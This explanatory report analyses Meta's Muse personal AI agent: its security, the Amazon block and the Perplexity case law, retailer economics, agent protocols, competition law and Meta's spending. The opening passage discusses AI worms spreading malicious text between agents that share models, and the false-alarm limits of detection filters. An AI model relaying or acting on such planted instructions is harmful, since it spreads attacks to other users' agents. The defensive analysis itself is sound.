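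Real friends share many contacts, so a chain would often run into Muses it had already reached and spread more slowly than this. Because Meta would run every Muse, it could block a malicious text on all of them as soon as it noticed it. But an attacker who found wording that worked on one Muse could expect it to work on most others, since they run on the same few models.

Filters help stop AI worms, but their mistakes add up over many messages. Cohen and colleagues built a detector that caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. If arranging a dinner took a dozen messages and mistakes were independent, such a filter would stop at least one harmless message for about one dinner in six. Meta could let a person review the stopped messages, but people who see many false alarms tend to approve everything.

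A more dependable defense is to limit what the messages can contain. If Ben's Muse can send only a date, a price limit and an item from a fixed list of foods to avoid, it can't send an instruction. Free text could go to Ana herself or to a model with no access to her accounts. This would make the network less flexible, but most steps in planning a dinner don't need free text.

The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI developers, recommends protections at several layers, including the model, the software around it and the tools it can use. It also lists technical challenges that need more research. Several layers make sense for Muse, because Sentinel might still stop a message that got past the model. But in the Toronto case, a message with a home address went through even though there was no attack.

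### Cambridge Analytica and the New Mexico order

On 21 October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica affair, five times what Meta agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission over privacy in 2019. The $25 billion is nearly 40% of Meta's third-quarter revenue and almost $12,000 for each resident of New Mexico. Meta plans to appeal, so the final amount could be much lower or zero.

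The Cambridge Analytica affair is a useful comparison because it showed that a few people's decision to install an app could expose many other people's data. About 270,000 people installed the quiz app, and Facebook estimated that Cambridge Analytica might have obtained data on up to 87 million users, or around 320 for every person who installed it. Facebook's rules at the time allowed the app to collect this data, so it didn't need to break into anyone's account.

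Muse differs in that its pages stay on the owner's virtual machine, and no outside developer automatically gets a copy. A network would make Muse more similar if one person's approval let other agents collect information about that person's friends. The safest design would let Ben's Muse share only what concerns Ben, so Ana's Muse couldn't get information about Carla from it. That rule would still be hard to apply to a message like "Ben is free unless Carla needs a lift to the clinic", which concerns both of them.

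The order punishes Meta for what it told consumers, so the exact wording of its promises about Muse matters, particularly on isolation and forgetting. Ana would be mistaken if she read "isolated" to mean that nothing Muse learned from her would ever leave her machine. That doesn't settle whether a court would call Meta's wording misleading, and Meta could point to its statement that other people's agents can't get in. The affair is also a decade old, so it is weak evidence about how secure Muse's software is, but it helps explain why people may want someone other than Meta to check.

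### What regulators have done about Muse

Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced on 23 November that he was leading a multistate consumer protection and privacy investigation of Muse. According to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), the announcement didn't name the other states. His office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents that can come before a lawsuit. Meta has 30 days to respond, so its answer is due around 23 December if the period began with the announcement.

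The demand covers how Meta uses data from Muse and any page that Muse creates "for every person in the user's life." It also covers minors' use of Muse and how well Meta checks users' ages. The investigation will consider whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws by failing to keep the product safe and secure. Knudsen called the allegations "troubling" but hasn't established that they are true. The documents could settle some open questions, including whether information about bank balances ever passed from one user to another.

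Muse opened in the United Kingdom despite regulators' criticism of firms that make agents. Privacy law didn't keep it out of the European Union, where it opened three months after the American launch. Meta's earlier assistant, Meta AI, took about a year and a half to reach the European Union after its American launch, partly because of a dispute with the Irish privacy regulator over training AI on Europeans' posts. Meta also had to connect Muse to local shops and services, and it doesn't appear to have said whether privacy rules contributed to the three-month wait.

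Meta's harder privacy problems in Europe will come after the launch. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), exempts a private person's address book, but it can still apply to a company that provides the tools for keeping one. It also sets stricter conditions for using information about health or religion, and Muse's notes on what a guest can't eat may reveal either. If Ben lived in Paris, he could ask Meta for a copy of the information about him or ask it to delete a page, without going through Ana. Meta might object to giving him a copy because the page also contains Ana's private thoughts, and the right to a copy mustn't harm other people's rights.

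Encrypting Ana's files with a key that only she held would protect them from Meta, from hackers who broke into Meta's systems and perhaps from a court order. But Meta then couldn't open Ben's page to show it to him, correct it or find out that it existed.

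## Whether retailers and rival platforms will take part

Muse can shop only where companies allow it. Amazon, the largest online retailer in the United States, blocked it 12 days after the launch, while Shopify and Walmart helped develop the standard for giving agents access. Most companies have not yet decided whether to allow it, and Amazon may still reverse its decision.

### Amazon's block

*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported, late on Sunday 20 September, that Amazon had blocked Muse from its store. People who sent Muse there saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, which customers accept when they shop there. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon had already asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta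 had declined.

Lara Hendrickson, an Amazon spokesperson, said that an app that shops for people at other companies' stores should "operate openly" and accept a store's decision not to take part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps, which have the same obligation to restaurants. Amazon also said that Meta never told it Muse would use its store, and that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. It accused Muse of scraping data from customers' accounts and said the app appeared to capture and store their login credentials.

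Meta didn't respond to reporters who asked about the block. It had said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into" passwords because they go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. That statement covers only what the AI model can read, whereas Amazon objects to another company keeping its customers' credentials at all. Meta's systems must hold the password in some form to enter it on Amazon's login page, so a serious breach at Meta could put Amazon accounts at risk.

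The complaint about scraping is harder to judge. If Ana asks when her parcel will arrive, Muse has to read her order page, and she would probably call that checking an order. But Muse may save what it reads in its memory, on computers run by Meta, which competes with Amazon for advertising. Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse out of its ad systems, but Amazon can't check whether it does.

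Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping agent and also plans to block those from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes an update to Amazon's website that keeps out dozens of AI bots.

By late November, Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss ending the block. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks, who said the main issues were search results and advertising and expected any deal to need approval from both chief executives. Neither company commented, and the two don't appear to have announced an agreement by early December, so the block was presumably still in place for the Christmas shopping season.

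Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in November that Amazon might allow outside agents that offered a "fair exchange of value." Meta plans to charge businesses when Muse completes a sale, so each company may expect the other to pay. Advertising could be just as hard to settle, because if Amazon sent Muse sponsored products alongside ordinary search results, Muse would have to either ignore listings that sellers had paid for or give them weight its user never asked for.

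Meta and Amazon have solved a similar problem before. In late 2023 they began letting people buy some Amazon products from ads on Facebook and Instagram without leaving the apps. But that arrangement brought Amazon customers through ads, which shoppers using Muse would bypass.

### The Perplexity precedent

The closest legal precedent is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay out of customers' accounts, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't authorize the assistant, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic.

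Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge issued a preliminary injunction that barred the assistant from Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, overturned the injunction on 4 August.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes a screenshot on the user's computer and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers reply with instructions, such as which button to click, and the user's browser carries them out. Only the user's computer contacts Amazon, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" the store. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and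 its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing.

In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the digital rights group EFF, Mozilla and others had urged the court to side with Perplexity. The opinion also mentions customers' interests, saying that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

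On 10 September the court refused to reconsider the August decision, apparently the latest ruling in the case. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the court something inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can show that those servers contacted its store directly, the main reason for the August decision will no longer apply.

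Even if Perplexity wins, the ruling may not help Meta much. Muse browses from a virtual machine in Meta's data centers, so Meta's hardware contacts the store. Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk when they don't go through the user's computer.

Muse's agents may also be easier to block than Comet. Amazon said it couldn't tell Comet's activity from a person's, since both came from the customer's browser. Muse's traffic presumably comes from Meta's network addresses, which Amazon can recognize even if Muse doesn't identify itself. Amazon therefore doesn't need to win a lawsuit to keep Muse out, and the August ruling doesn't require it to serve anyone's agent.

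Meta also helped create the legal precedent that is most dangerous to it. In 2016, as Facebook, it won a case against Power Ventures, which logged in to Facebook for people who had shared their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a platform may withdraw such a company's access even if users consent. If the company continues after a cease-and-desist letter, that counts as unauthorized access. Amazon has asked Meta to stop, but it isn't clear whether Amazon has sent a formal letter.

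Meta could reply that each virtual machine is effectively the user's own computer and that Meta only hosts it. Eric Goldman, a law professor, mentions a helpful comparison in a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The cable company Cablevision let customers record television programs on equipment at its premises, and a court held that the customers, rather than Cablevision, made the copies because they pressed the record button. That was a copyright case, so a judge in a hacking case wouldn't have to follow it.

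Amazon's other option is contract law. The Ninth Circuit wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left Amazon free to enforce its terms. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) gives the example of hiQ, a data company that collected public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the anti-hacking law, but a lower court then found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

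Amazon's customers are the ones who accepted its terms, and Goldman points out that this could expose those who use Muse to legal claims. Goldman thinks it would be bad if people had to check whether each website allowed their software, but also asks why the law shouldn't support a company that has clearly said no to such software. Amazon is unlikely to sue shoppers for using Muse, though it could suspend their accounts.

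### What retailers could lose

A shop that admits agents may keep the sale but lose the chance to interest the customer in anything else. Someone who comes to buy printer ink might notice a desk lamp, join a loyalty program or see an ad, while Muse would only buy the ink. Practical Ecommerce describes how agents skip the sponsored products and recommendations that Amazon puts throughout its search results. Amazon's advertising brings in $68.6 billion a year, almost 10% of its revenue.

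Retailers also lose what they could learn from the products people look at and reject. If Muse compares coats elsewhere and then buys one, the store sees only the final choice. Over time, customers may start to think of Muse as the place they shop, and the store would become a supplier that Muse could replace. According to Herrera, Amazon's executives worry about this as well as about ads.

Shops need to tell people from bots for practical reasons too. Muse may log in to a customer's account from an unfamiliar data center and order something expensive, just as a thief with a stolen password might. A shop that can't tell the two apart has to either block both and lose a customer, or admit both and perhaps refund a stolen purchase. Ticket sellers have fought automated buyers for many years. If shops can't identify agents, they can't set different limits for them, such as one concert ticket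 per person. Shops also have to pay for the return when an agent orders the wrong size.

These are good reasons to make agents identify themselves, which Muse didn't do at Amazon, but weaker reasons to ban them completely. A store that could recognize Muse could limit what it does, and the Personal Agent Protocol supports that. Stores would still lose ad revenue and impulse purchases, but customers have little reason to protect the money stores make by distracting them.

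Amazon hasn't applied its principle of consent very consistently, and it treated some small retailers much as Muse later treated Amazon. Its own experimental agent, Buy for Me, purchases goods from other retailers' websites for Amazon customers. Gehan and McLaughlin reported for The Information that some small retailers objected when Amazon showed their products without asking.

### Why some companies want agents

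Sierra and Meta argue that people will send agents whether or not companies invite them, so companies are better off setting the terms. Sierra sells business agents and would gain if there were more personal agents to deal with its agents. The other main supporters, Shopify and Stripe, have less to lose than Amazon. Shopify provides software for independent shops and Stripe processes payments, so both earn more when merchants sell more, whether a customer or an agent places the order.

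Walmart's position is closer to Amazon's, since it runs a large store and sells ads. But ads make up only about 1% of its revenue, and every Muse user Amazon turns away is a potential Walmart customer. Walmart also controls which of its products Muse can choose from. These are inferences from how the companies make money, and their actual reasons may differ.

A simple calculation shows why retailers might reach different decisions. Suppose a retailer makes a profit of *m* on an order, earns another *a* from ads and add-on sales when the customer visits in person, and would pay Meta a fee of *f*. Some of Muse's orders would be new business, each worth *m* − *f*. The rest would come from people who would have visited anyway, and the retailer would lose *a* + *f* on each. If *s* is the share of new orders, the retailer gains when

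*s* > (*a* + *f*) ÷ (*m* + *a*).

In a hypothetical example, a $100 order brings a $10 profit and carries a $2 fee. To break even, a retailer that earned $8 from ads and add-ons would need 56% of Muse's orders to be new, while a small shop that earned $1 from them would need only 27%. Small shops would also probably get more new customers, because few people would have found them without help.

This calculation could change for Amazon if Muse grows. Muse had only about 2.5 million daily users in October, and Jassy said that month that few customers were buying through outside agents because the experience was "still not great." Amazon therefore loses few sales by blocking Muse. If 50 million people shopped with Muse and Amazon still blocked it, many of them would buy from Walmart instead. A larger share of the orders Amazon could get through Muse would then be sales it would otherwise lose.

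Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that agents could account for $190 billion to $385 billion of US online spending by 2030, or 10% to 20% of the total. Retailers that believe this estimate can safely wait a year or two, but probably not until 2030. A National Retail Federation survey in November found that roughly half of holiday shoppers planned to use AI in some way. This is weaker evidence of demand for agents, because asking a chatbot for gift ideas would count.

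Osmonbekov reports that Li was describing businesses wary of giving up their relationships with customers when she predicted that adoption "will likely be uneven." She expects proof of safety to win them over, but if Muse worked perfectly, it might draw even more people away from a store's own pages. Proof of safety would address Amazon's concerns about credentials but not those about ads.

### Who has adopted the protocol

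Meta and Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol on 6 October with Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). Three days later, Sierra named 35 more "design partners," including Visa, Mastercard, Cloudflare and OpenAI.

OpenAI became a design partner even though its Dots agents, launched in late September, compete with Muse. But design partners advise on the standard and don't necessarily use it, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have said that its agents look for companies' protocol files. As of 11 October, poppy.md had found no mention of Anthropic, Google or Amazon among the partners, and none of them appears to have joined since. However, the standard lets companies serve agents through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol.

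Fewer companies use the protocol than have endorsed it. On the agents' side, Muse uses it, and Datalayer has built software for it. Sierra says it is turned on for every Shopify merchant. That covers a huge number of shops, because Shopify could add it without any work from them. Mercury and Turkish Airlines have also started using it. None of these companies seems to have published how many orders or bookings agents complete through it.

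Other standards cover parts of the same process, and several companies support more than one.

| Standard | Sponsor | Purpose | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Agent Protocol | Meta and Sierra | Signing in to a company and acting there for a customer | Muse, Shopify merchants and a few others |
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | Connecting AI programs to tools and data | Widespread, including at OpenAI and Google |
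| Agent2Agent | Google, now the Linux Foundation | Messages between agents | More than 100 companies backed it by mid-2025 |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, with Shopify and retailers | Finding products, checkout and returns | Backed by Shopify and several large retailers |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Paying from inside an agent | ChatGPT began using it in September 2025 |
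| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa and Cloudflare | Proving which agent is visiting | Both sponsors also advise on Meta and Sierra's protocol |
| PACT | Decagon and Instinct | Proving an agent's identity and authority | Both sponsors now also work on Meta and Sierra's protocol |

Shopify supports both Google's commerce standard and Meta's protocol, and Stripe supports both OpenAI's and Meta's. Supporting two standards takes little extra work because they mostly cover different steps, and it keeps Shopify and Stripe from depending on one AI company. Their support for Meta's protocol is therefore weaker evidence that they expect Muse to succeed. But supporting both also means that the shops' work on the protocol could still be useful if Muse loses to another agent.

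### Whether other agents could join

The Personal Agent Protocol is open to any company's agent, and its license lets anyone build on it for free. So Muse users would have no special access to shops unless Meta created some, such as a direct link to Business Agent on WhatsApp. The part of the network that connects people to each other could be much less open. Meta doesn't appear to have said whether Ana's Muse could arrange dinner with a friend who uses Instinct or one of OpenAI's Dots.

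Users would gain a lot from an open network. Suppose a third of adults have a Muse and another third have a different company's agent. The chance that all six guests at a dinner party have a Muse is (⅓)⁶, or about one in 730. If agents can work across companies, the chance that all six have a usable agent rises to (⅔)⁶, or about one in 11. Both figures again treat the guests as a random sample of adults.

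Letting other companies' agents connect to Muses would gain Meta users but weaken its hold on them, because they could switch agents and still reach their friends' Muses. Meta has mostly chosen to make WhatsApp harder to leave rather than more useful, letting people message users of other apps only in Europe, where the law requires it.

Security is a better argument for starting with a closed network, because after an attack Meta could fix every Muse at once but not another company's agent. Meta could still admit outside agents gradually and accept only a fixed set of details from them, such as dates and price limits. The Agent2Agent protocol could carry the messages, so Meta wouldn't need to invent a standard.

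### What competition law could require

US law does little to help Muse users or rival agents. Even a monopolist is usually free to choose whom it deals with. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a ski resort company that had ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller competitor, but in *Trinko* (2004) it described that case as near the limit of antitrust liability. Amazon has never agreed to admit Muse, so it hasn't ended a comparable arrangement. The Federal Trade Commission accuses Amazon of illegally maintaining a monopoly in a case due for trial in February 2027. A loss could make Amazon more cautious about excluding agents, although the case isn't about Muse.

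A company that wanted to join a closed Muse network would have to show that Meta was dominant in some market. In November 2025, a federal judge found that Meta had no monopoly in personal social networking, and its position in personal agents is much newer. The more than 10 million people who had set up Muse by October could have chosen from several competing agents instead.

European law goes further. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an Italian energy company's app onto Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that a dominant company that has built a platform for others to use may have to admit a new app, even if the app could survive without the platform. The stricter traditional test still applies if the company built the platform only for itself. Meta would therefore face less legal risk in Europe if it kept the network closed from the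 start than if it invited other agents and later shut them out. *Aspen Skiing* gives it a similar incentive in the United States.

The EU also has the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for very large platforms, including Amazon's marketplace. It requires Amazon to give users continuous access to their own data, including through a company they authorize. A shopper in Paris might therefore be able to have Muse read her Amazon orders, but the data-access rule wouldn't require Amazon to let Muse place orders for her.

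WhatsApp and Messenger also fall under the act, so Meta has to let other messaging services connect to them. This rule is about messages between people, and it isn't clear that it would cover two agents arranging a dinner. In December 2025, the European Commission opened a separate antitrust investigation of Meta's decision to bar other companies' general AI assistants from WhatsApp's business tools, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy. The same complaint would apply if Muse could message people and shops on WhatsApp while competing agents couldn't.

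The act also covers virtual assistants, a category that could include Muse. If the rules applied to Muse, Meta would have to give other companies' services free access to the features its own services use, which could include the connections between Muses. The rules normally apply once a service has had 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years, though the Commission can act sooner after an investigation. At October's North American rate of one adult in thirty, Muse would have about 12 million users in the EU. It would need about one adult in eight to reach 45 million users, and by then many people might already have chosen Muse because no other agent could reach their friends.

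## Whether Meta can pay for it

Every shop that admits Muse could one day pay Meta a fee, but Meta pays for the computing whether or not Muse sells anything. On the October call, Evercore ISI analyst Mark Mahaney asked whether Meta could still build a large audience first and make money from it later, as it usually does. Zuckerberg answered that Meta would start earning "somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook," according to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*.

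The usual approach worked because adding a person to Instagram costs Meta very little. But a new Muse user needs computing from the first day, so the fast growth Zuckerberg wants for the network raises Meta's costs well before it brings in much income.

### Why an agent uses so much computing

An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot, partly because it calls the model again at every step. Each call usually has to include the earlier steps, or the model would have no record of, for example, which hotel dates the agent had already tried.

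In the made-up hotel booking from earlier, Muse clicked through 15 web pages of 5,000 tokens each. That is 75,000 tokens if the model reads each page once. If every page stays in view, though, the model reads one page at the first step, two at the second and 15 at the last:

5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 15) = 600,000 tokens.

A booking with twice as many pages would need almost four times as many tokens, so costs rise quickly as tasks get longer. Developers reduce the cost by storing the model's work on text it has already processed. If reusing that work costs a tenth as much as processing new text, the booking costs the same as about 127,500 new tokens, which is still hundreds of times more than a short chat reply.

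Muse also works without being asked, updating its notes on people every hour and looking for things to suggest. Each user's virtual machine adds to the bill too. At 8 GB each, ten million machines would need 80 million GB of memory if they all ran at once. Meta presumably pauses most idle machines, but it can't pause those that are working overnight.

Zuckerberg has called Muse "very compute intensive," but Meta doesn't appear to have published what an average one costs to run.

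### What Meta is spending

Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets, which at Meta are mostly AI servers and data centers. Free cash flow is the cash from operations that remains after this spending. The table uses figures from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), and the middle column is the sum of the other two.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Cash from operations | Free cash flow |
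|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $19.4 billion | about $30.0 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $31 billion | about $31.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $34.9 billion | about $32.8 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Meta's capital expenditure rose 80% in a year, while its cash from operations rose about 9%. The latest quarter was its first with negative free cash flow since 2012, according to 金融界's *自由现金流转负，Meta仍继续押注AI，市场为何没有选择抛售？* (2026). Analysts had expected higher capital expenditure, about $41.1 billion. If Meta had spent that much and nothing else had changed, free cash flow would have been about minus $8.3 billion.

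Meta also recorded a charge of almost $10 billion for a settlement with US states over teenagers' safety. The charge cut its profit sharply, but Meta will pay the states over the next decade, so the settlement probably accounts for little of the fall in cash.

Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, compared with $72.2 billion in 2025. The low end of the forecast was $125 billion until July, when Meta (2026) raised it to $130 billion. Analysts quoted that month in 中财网's *Meta资本支出或大幅上调 2027年规模将超2000亿* (2026) expected $210 billion to $215 billion in 2027 and perhaps $265 billion in 2028. Those estimates predate Muse, and Meta hasn't given its own figure for either year.

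Some of this future spending is already hard to avoid. 李 reports in *高管揭示Meta AI订阅变现新路* that at the end of September, Meta had about $810 billion of commitments under leases that hadn't started and contracts it couldn't cancel. That is roughly three years of revenue at the current rate, though Meta will pay it over a longer period.

None of these figures is the cost of Muse alone, because Meta uses the same data centers to train its models, choose what people see on Instagram and decide which ads to show. Meta would have spent most of this year's money even if it had never launched an agent. But Zuckerberg said Meta was building capacity to serve more than a billion Muse users, so Muse is now one of the reasons for the spending.

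### What a transaction fee could bring in

Meta hasn't disclosed what fee rate it will charge, which sellers will pay the fee or when the fee will begin, according to 李's account of an interview Wang gave to the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in October. Meta doesn't appear to have done so since.

Meta's apps earn "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user. Osmonbekov reports that Zuckerberg told analysts he expects Muse to reach "an even higher level over time" because of the shopping it already handles. The table uses three illustrative rates to show what it would take to earn $300 a year per user from fees alone.

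| Fee rate | Purchases needed per user | At $200 each | If only a quarter of users shop, purchases per shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $15,000 | 75 a year | $60,000 |
| 5% | $6,000 | 30 a year | $24,000 |
| 10% | $3,000 | 15 a year | $12,000 |

The last column is closest to how people use Muse now, since a little over a quarter of users shop with it. That share could rise, and so could the number of purchases per shopper, which Meta hasn't published.

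People's total spending also limits what Meta can earn from fees. Americans bought about $1.2 trillion of goods online in 2024, according to the Census Bureau, or roughly $4,500 per adult. If Muse handled every one of those purchases, a 2% fee would earn Meta $90 per adult. Meta would need a rate of almost 7% to reach $300. Travel would help because the Census figure mostly excludes it. Muse's $200 average includes travel, according to 东方财富网's summary of the call, so a few expensive flights could be raising that average well above the size of most orders.

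A fee of 5% to 10% wouldn't be unusual. Amazon charges most outside sellers 8% to 15%, and Meta once took 5% of sales that shoppers completed inside Instagram. But many shops couldn't afford it on top of their other costs. With a $2 fee on a $100 order, the small shop in the earlier example needed 27% of Muse's orders to be new business. A $5 fee raises that to 55%, and a $10 fee takes the shop's whole profit, so the shop can't gain even if every order is new.

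A fee of that size would be easier to justify for hotels, which often pay booking sites 15% or more, but Meta might have to share it with partners such as Expedia.

Meta's income also depends on who pays the card processing fee. Stripe's standard US charge for an online payment is 2.9% plus 30 cents, or $6.10 on a $200 purchase. If Meta had to cover that out of a 2% fee, it would lose $2.10 on the sale. Meta may be planning its own wallet partly to keep these costs down.

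At the current scale, the fee would bring in very little. If 2.5 million people had each made one $200 purchase by the October call, a 5% fee would have earned $25 million, which would cover less than two hours of Meta's capital expenditure that quarter.

Shopping by agents is growing, and Muse seems to have a large share of it. *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic* (Prior, 2026) reports that the security company HUMAN attributed about 70% of agents' activity on retail sites to Muse at the peak of Cyber Week, the sales period around Thanksgiving. The figure measures activity, not sales, so an agent that clicks through 15 pages to buy a coat may count for more than one that buys it in two steps. It also doesn't show agents' share of all shopping.

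Even a dominant share of shopping through agents might not pay for the data centers. If Muse handled all the US online spending that Morgan Stanley expects to go through agents by 2030, a 5% fee would earn Meta about $10 billion to $19 billion a year, a small fraction of what Meta is spending in 2026 alone. To earn much more from shopping, Meta would need a higher fee, many more sales abroad or much faster adoption than Morgan Stanley expects.

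### Subscriptions and advertising

Subscriptions, at $20 or $100 a month, are the simplest way to cover the cost of serving people who give Muse long tasks, because subscribers pay whether or not they buy anything. Meta also intends to sell plans to businesses, but Wang gave no prices for them in the Nikkei interview. Assuming a billion users, Jefferies estimates that subscriptions would bring in $10.8 billion a year, only about as much as the low end of the shopping estimate.

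Neely (2026), in *Meta free-agent economics*, predicted in September that Muse would stay free and that Meta would earn money from "sponsored recommendations, preferred merchants" and a share of each transaction. Neely thinks OpenAI and other companies that depend on subscriptions would struggle to match this because they lack Meta's ad systems and merchant relationships. Wang has since contradicted part of this forecast, telling Nikkei that Muse has no ads and that Meta has no plans to add any.

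Muse could still bring in advertising money indirectly. In 东方财富网's translation of the call, Zuckerberg said another part of the business model was letting users connect Muse to Meta's other services to make the content and ads there more personal. Someone whose Muse was planning a ski trip might then see ads for ski jackets on Instagram. This would be consistent with keeping ads out of Muse itself, and it could explain why MarketWatch included ads among the ways Zuckerberg expected to earn money from Muse.

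If many people agreed to this connection, it could be worth more to Meta than the fee, because advertisers want to know what people plan to do. But it would also weaken the appeal of Meta's promise to keep conversations with Muse out of its ad systems, because the promise might then hold only for users who never made the connection. Zuckerberg doesn't appear to have said whether the connection would be off by default.

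### A tenfold gain in efficiency

Zuckerberg expects Muse to use computing more than ten times as efficiently within a year. He said that Muse could make a profit once its revenue had grown, and a high profit within a few years if efficiency kept improving quickly after that first year, which he considered likely.

The first target looks realistic by past standards. Epoch AI, a research group, found in March 2025 that the price of a given level of language model performance had fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. Stanford's *AI Index Report* for 2025 calculated that matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, became 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Falling prices can reflect lower profits rather than greater efficiency, but Google reported that the energy used by the median text prompt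 in its Gemini apps fell 33-fold in a year.

Meta also has several ways to reduce the cost. Zuckerberg said a smaller model with the abilities of Muse Wonder would arrive soon, and that Meta would keep training small, efficient models to imitate its largest ones. The Personal Agent Protocol could help as much as a better model. In the hotel example, using a programming interface instead of clicking through pages reduced the number of tokens at least 25-fold, although Muse can do this only with companies that have set one up.

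These trends measure the cost of a fixed workload, but Meta's workload will change. According to Zuckerberg, Muse Wonder improved answers and made people use Muse more and stay with it longer. If each stronger model has that effect, Meta has good reason to keep moving users to models that cost more to run, and users will give them longer tasks. The virtual machines won't get cheaper at the same rate, because they need ordinary processors and memory, whose cost doesn't fall when language models become more efficient.

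A rough budget shows how much depends on this. Suppose 3% of users subscribe at an average of $30 a month, as in the Jefferies estimate. Another quarter of a typical group of users makes one $200 purchase a month, on which Meta takes 5%. Averaged over everyone, Meta earns

0.03 × $30 + 0.25 × $10 = $3.40 per user per month.

Suppose the average user has Muse do 15 tasks a month, each as demanding as the hotel booking, and that a million new tokens cost Meta $5. The tokens would cost about $9.60 per user each month, nearly three times the income, not counting virtual machines. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, they would cost under $1 and Muse would make money, but the profit would disappear if people then gave it ten times as much work.

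All of these inputs except the subscription price range are guesses, and Meta's real cost per token may be much lower. But the budget shows why a tenfold gain could decide whether growth helps or hurts Meta. At $9.60 a month each, ten million users would cost about $1.2 billion a year, which Meta can easily afford. A billion users would cost $115 billion, and still about $11.5 billion after the tenfold gain.

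Income per user would probably fall as Muse spread. Meta earns about $69 a year from ads per daily user worldwide, but several hundred dollars from each American, and most of a billion Muse users would live outside the United States. They would use about as much computing per task as Americans do, but would spend less in shops and be less likely to pay $20 a month. Zuckerberg's plan to sign up as many people as possible quickly therefore conflicts with his plan to make the network profitable, unless costs fall far enough to make users in poorer countries worth serving for free.

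### Where the money could come from

Advertising pays for the network for now, and Meta's third-quarter results support Zuckerberg's claim that it can fund the network's expansion, at least the running costs. Ad revenue reached $63.1 billion as both the number of ads and the average price per ad rose, and Meta would have made an operating profit of $22.9 billion without the settlement.

He also argued that Meta can spread its costs over several businesses. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so Meta wants to run Muse Wonder in Muse and also sell it to other companies through its new enterprise division. If Muse grew slowly, Meta could use the same servers for those customers or for its ad systems. This makes the investment less risky than building data centers for Muse alone, but only if at least one of the other businesses grows enough to use the spare servers.

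New data centers, however, already cost more than Meta's operations bring in. At the end of September, Meta had $82.4 billion in cash and securities and $83.7 billion in debt. *$70 Billion Forecasting Gap Puts Meta Platforms* (Prior, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings, which assesses how likely companies are to repay their debts, and Wall Street analysts differ by $70 billion on how much cash Meta will burn.

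Meta's new class of non-voting stock would give it another source of money. In January 2027, existing shareholders will receive these Class C shares in what amounts to a two-for-one split. The split itself won't raise cash, because it only doubles the number of shares. But Meta could later sell more Class C shares to investors, pay employees with them or use them to buy companies, without reducing Zuckerberg's control over shareholder votes.

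Meta said it had no specific plan to raise money this way. But in a filing to shareholders, it mentioned that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). Meta's third-quarter profit and earnings per share imply about 2.6 billion shares, which were worth roughly $1.7 trillion at the closing price on 22 October. Selling $200 billion of new shares at that price would leave existing shareholders with about 89% of the company.

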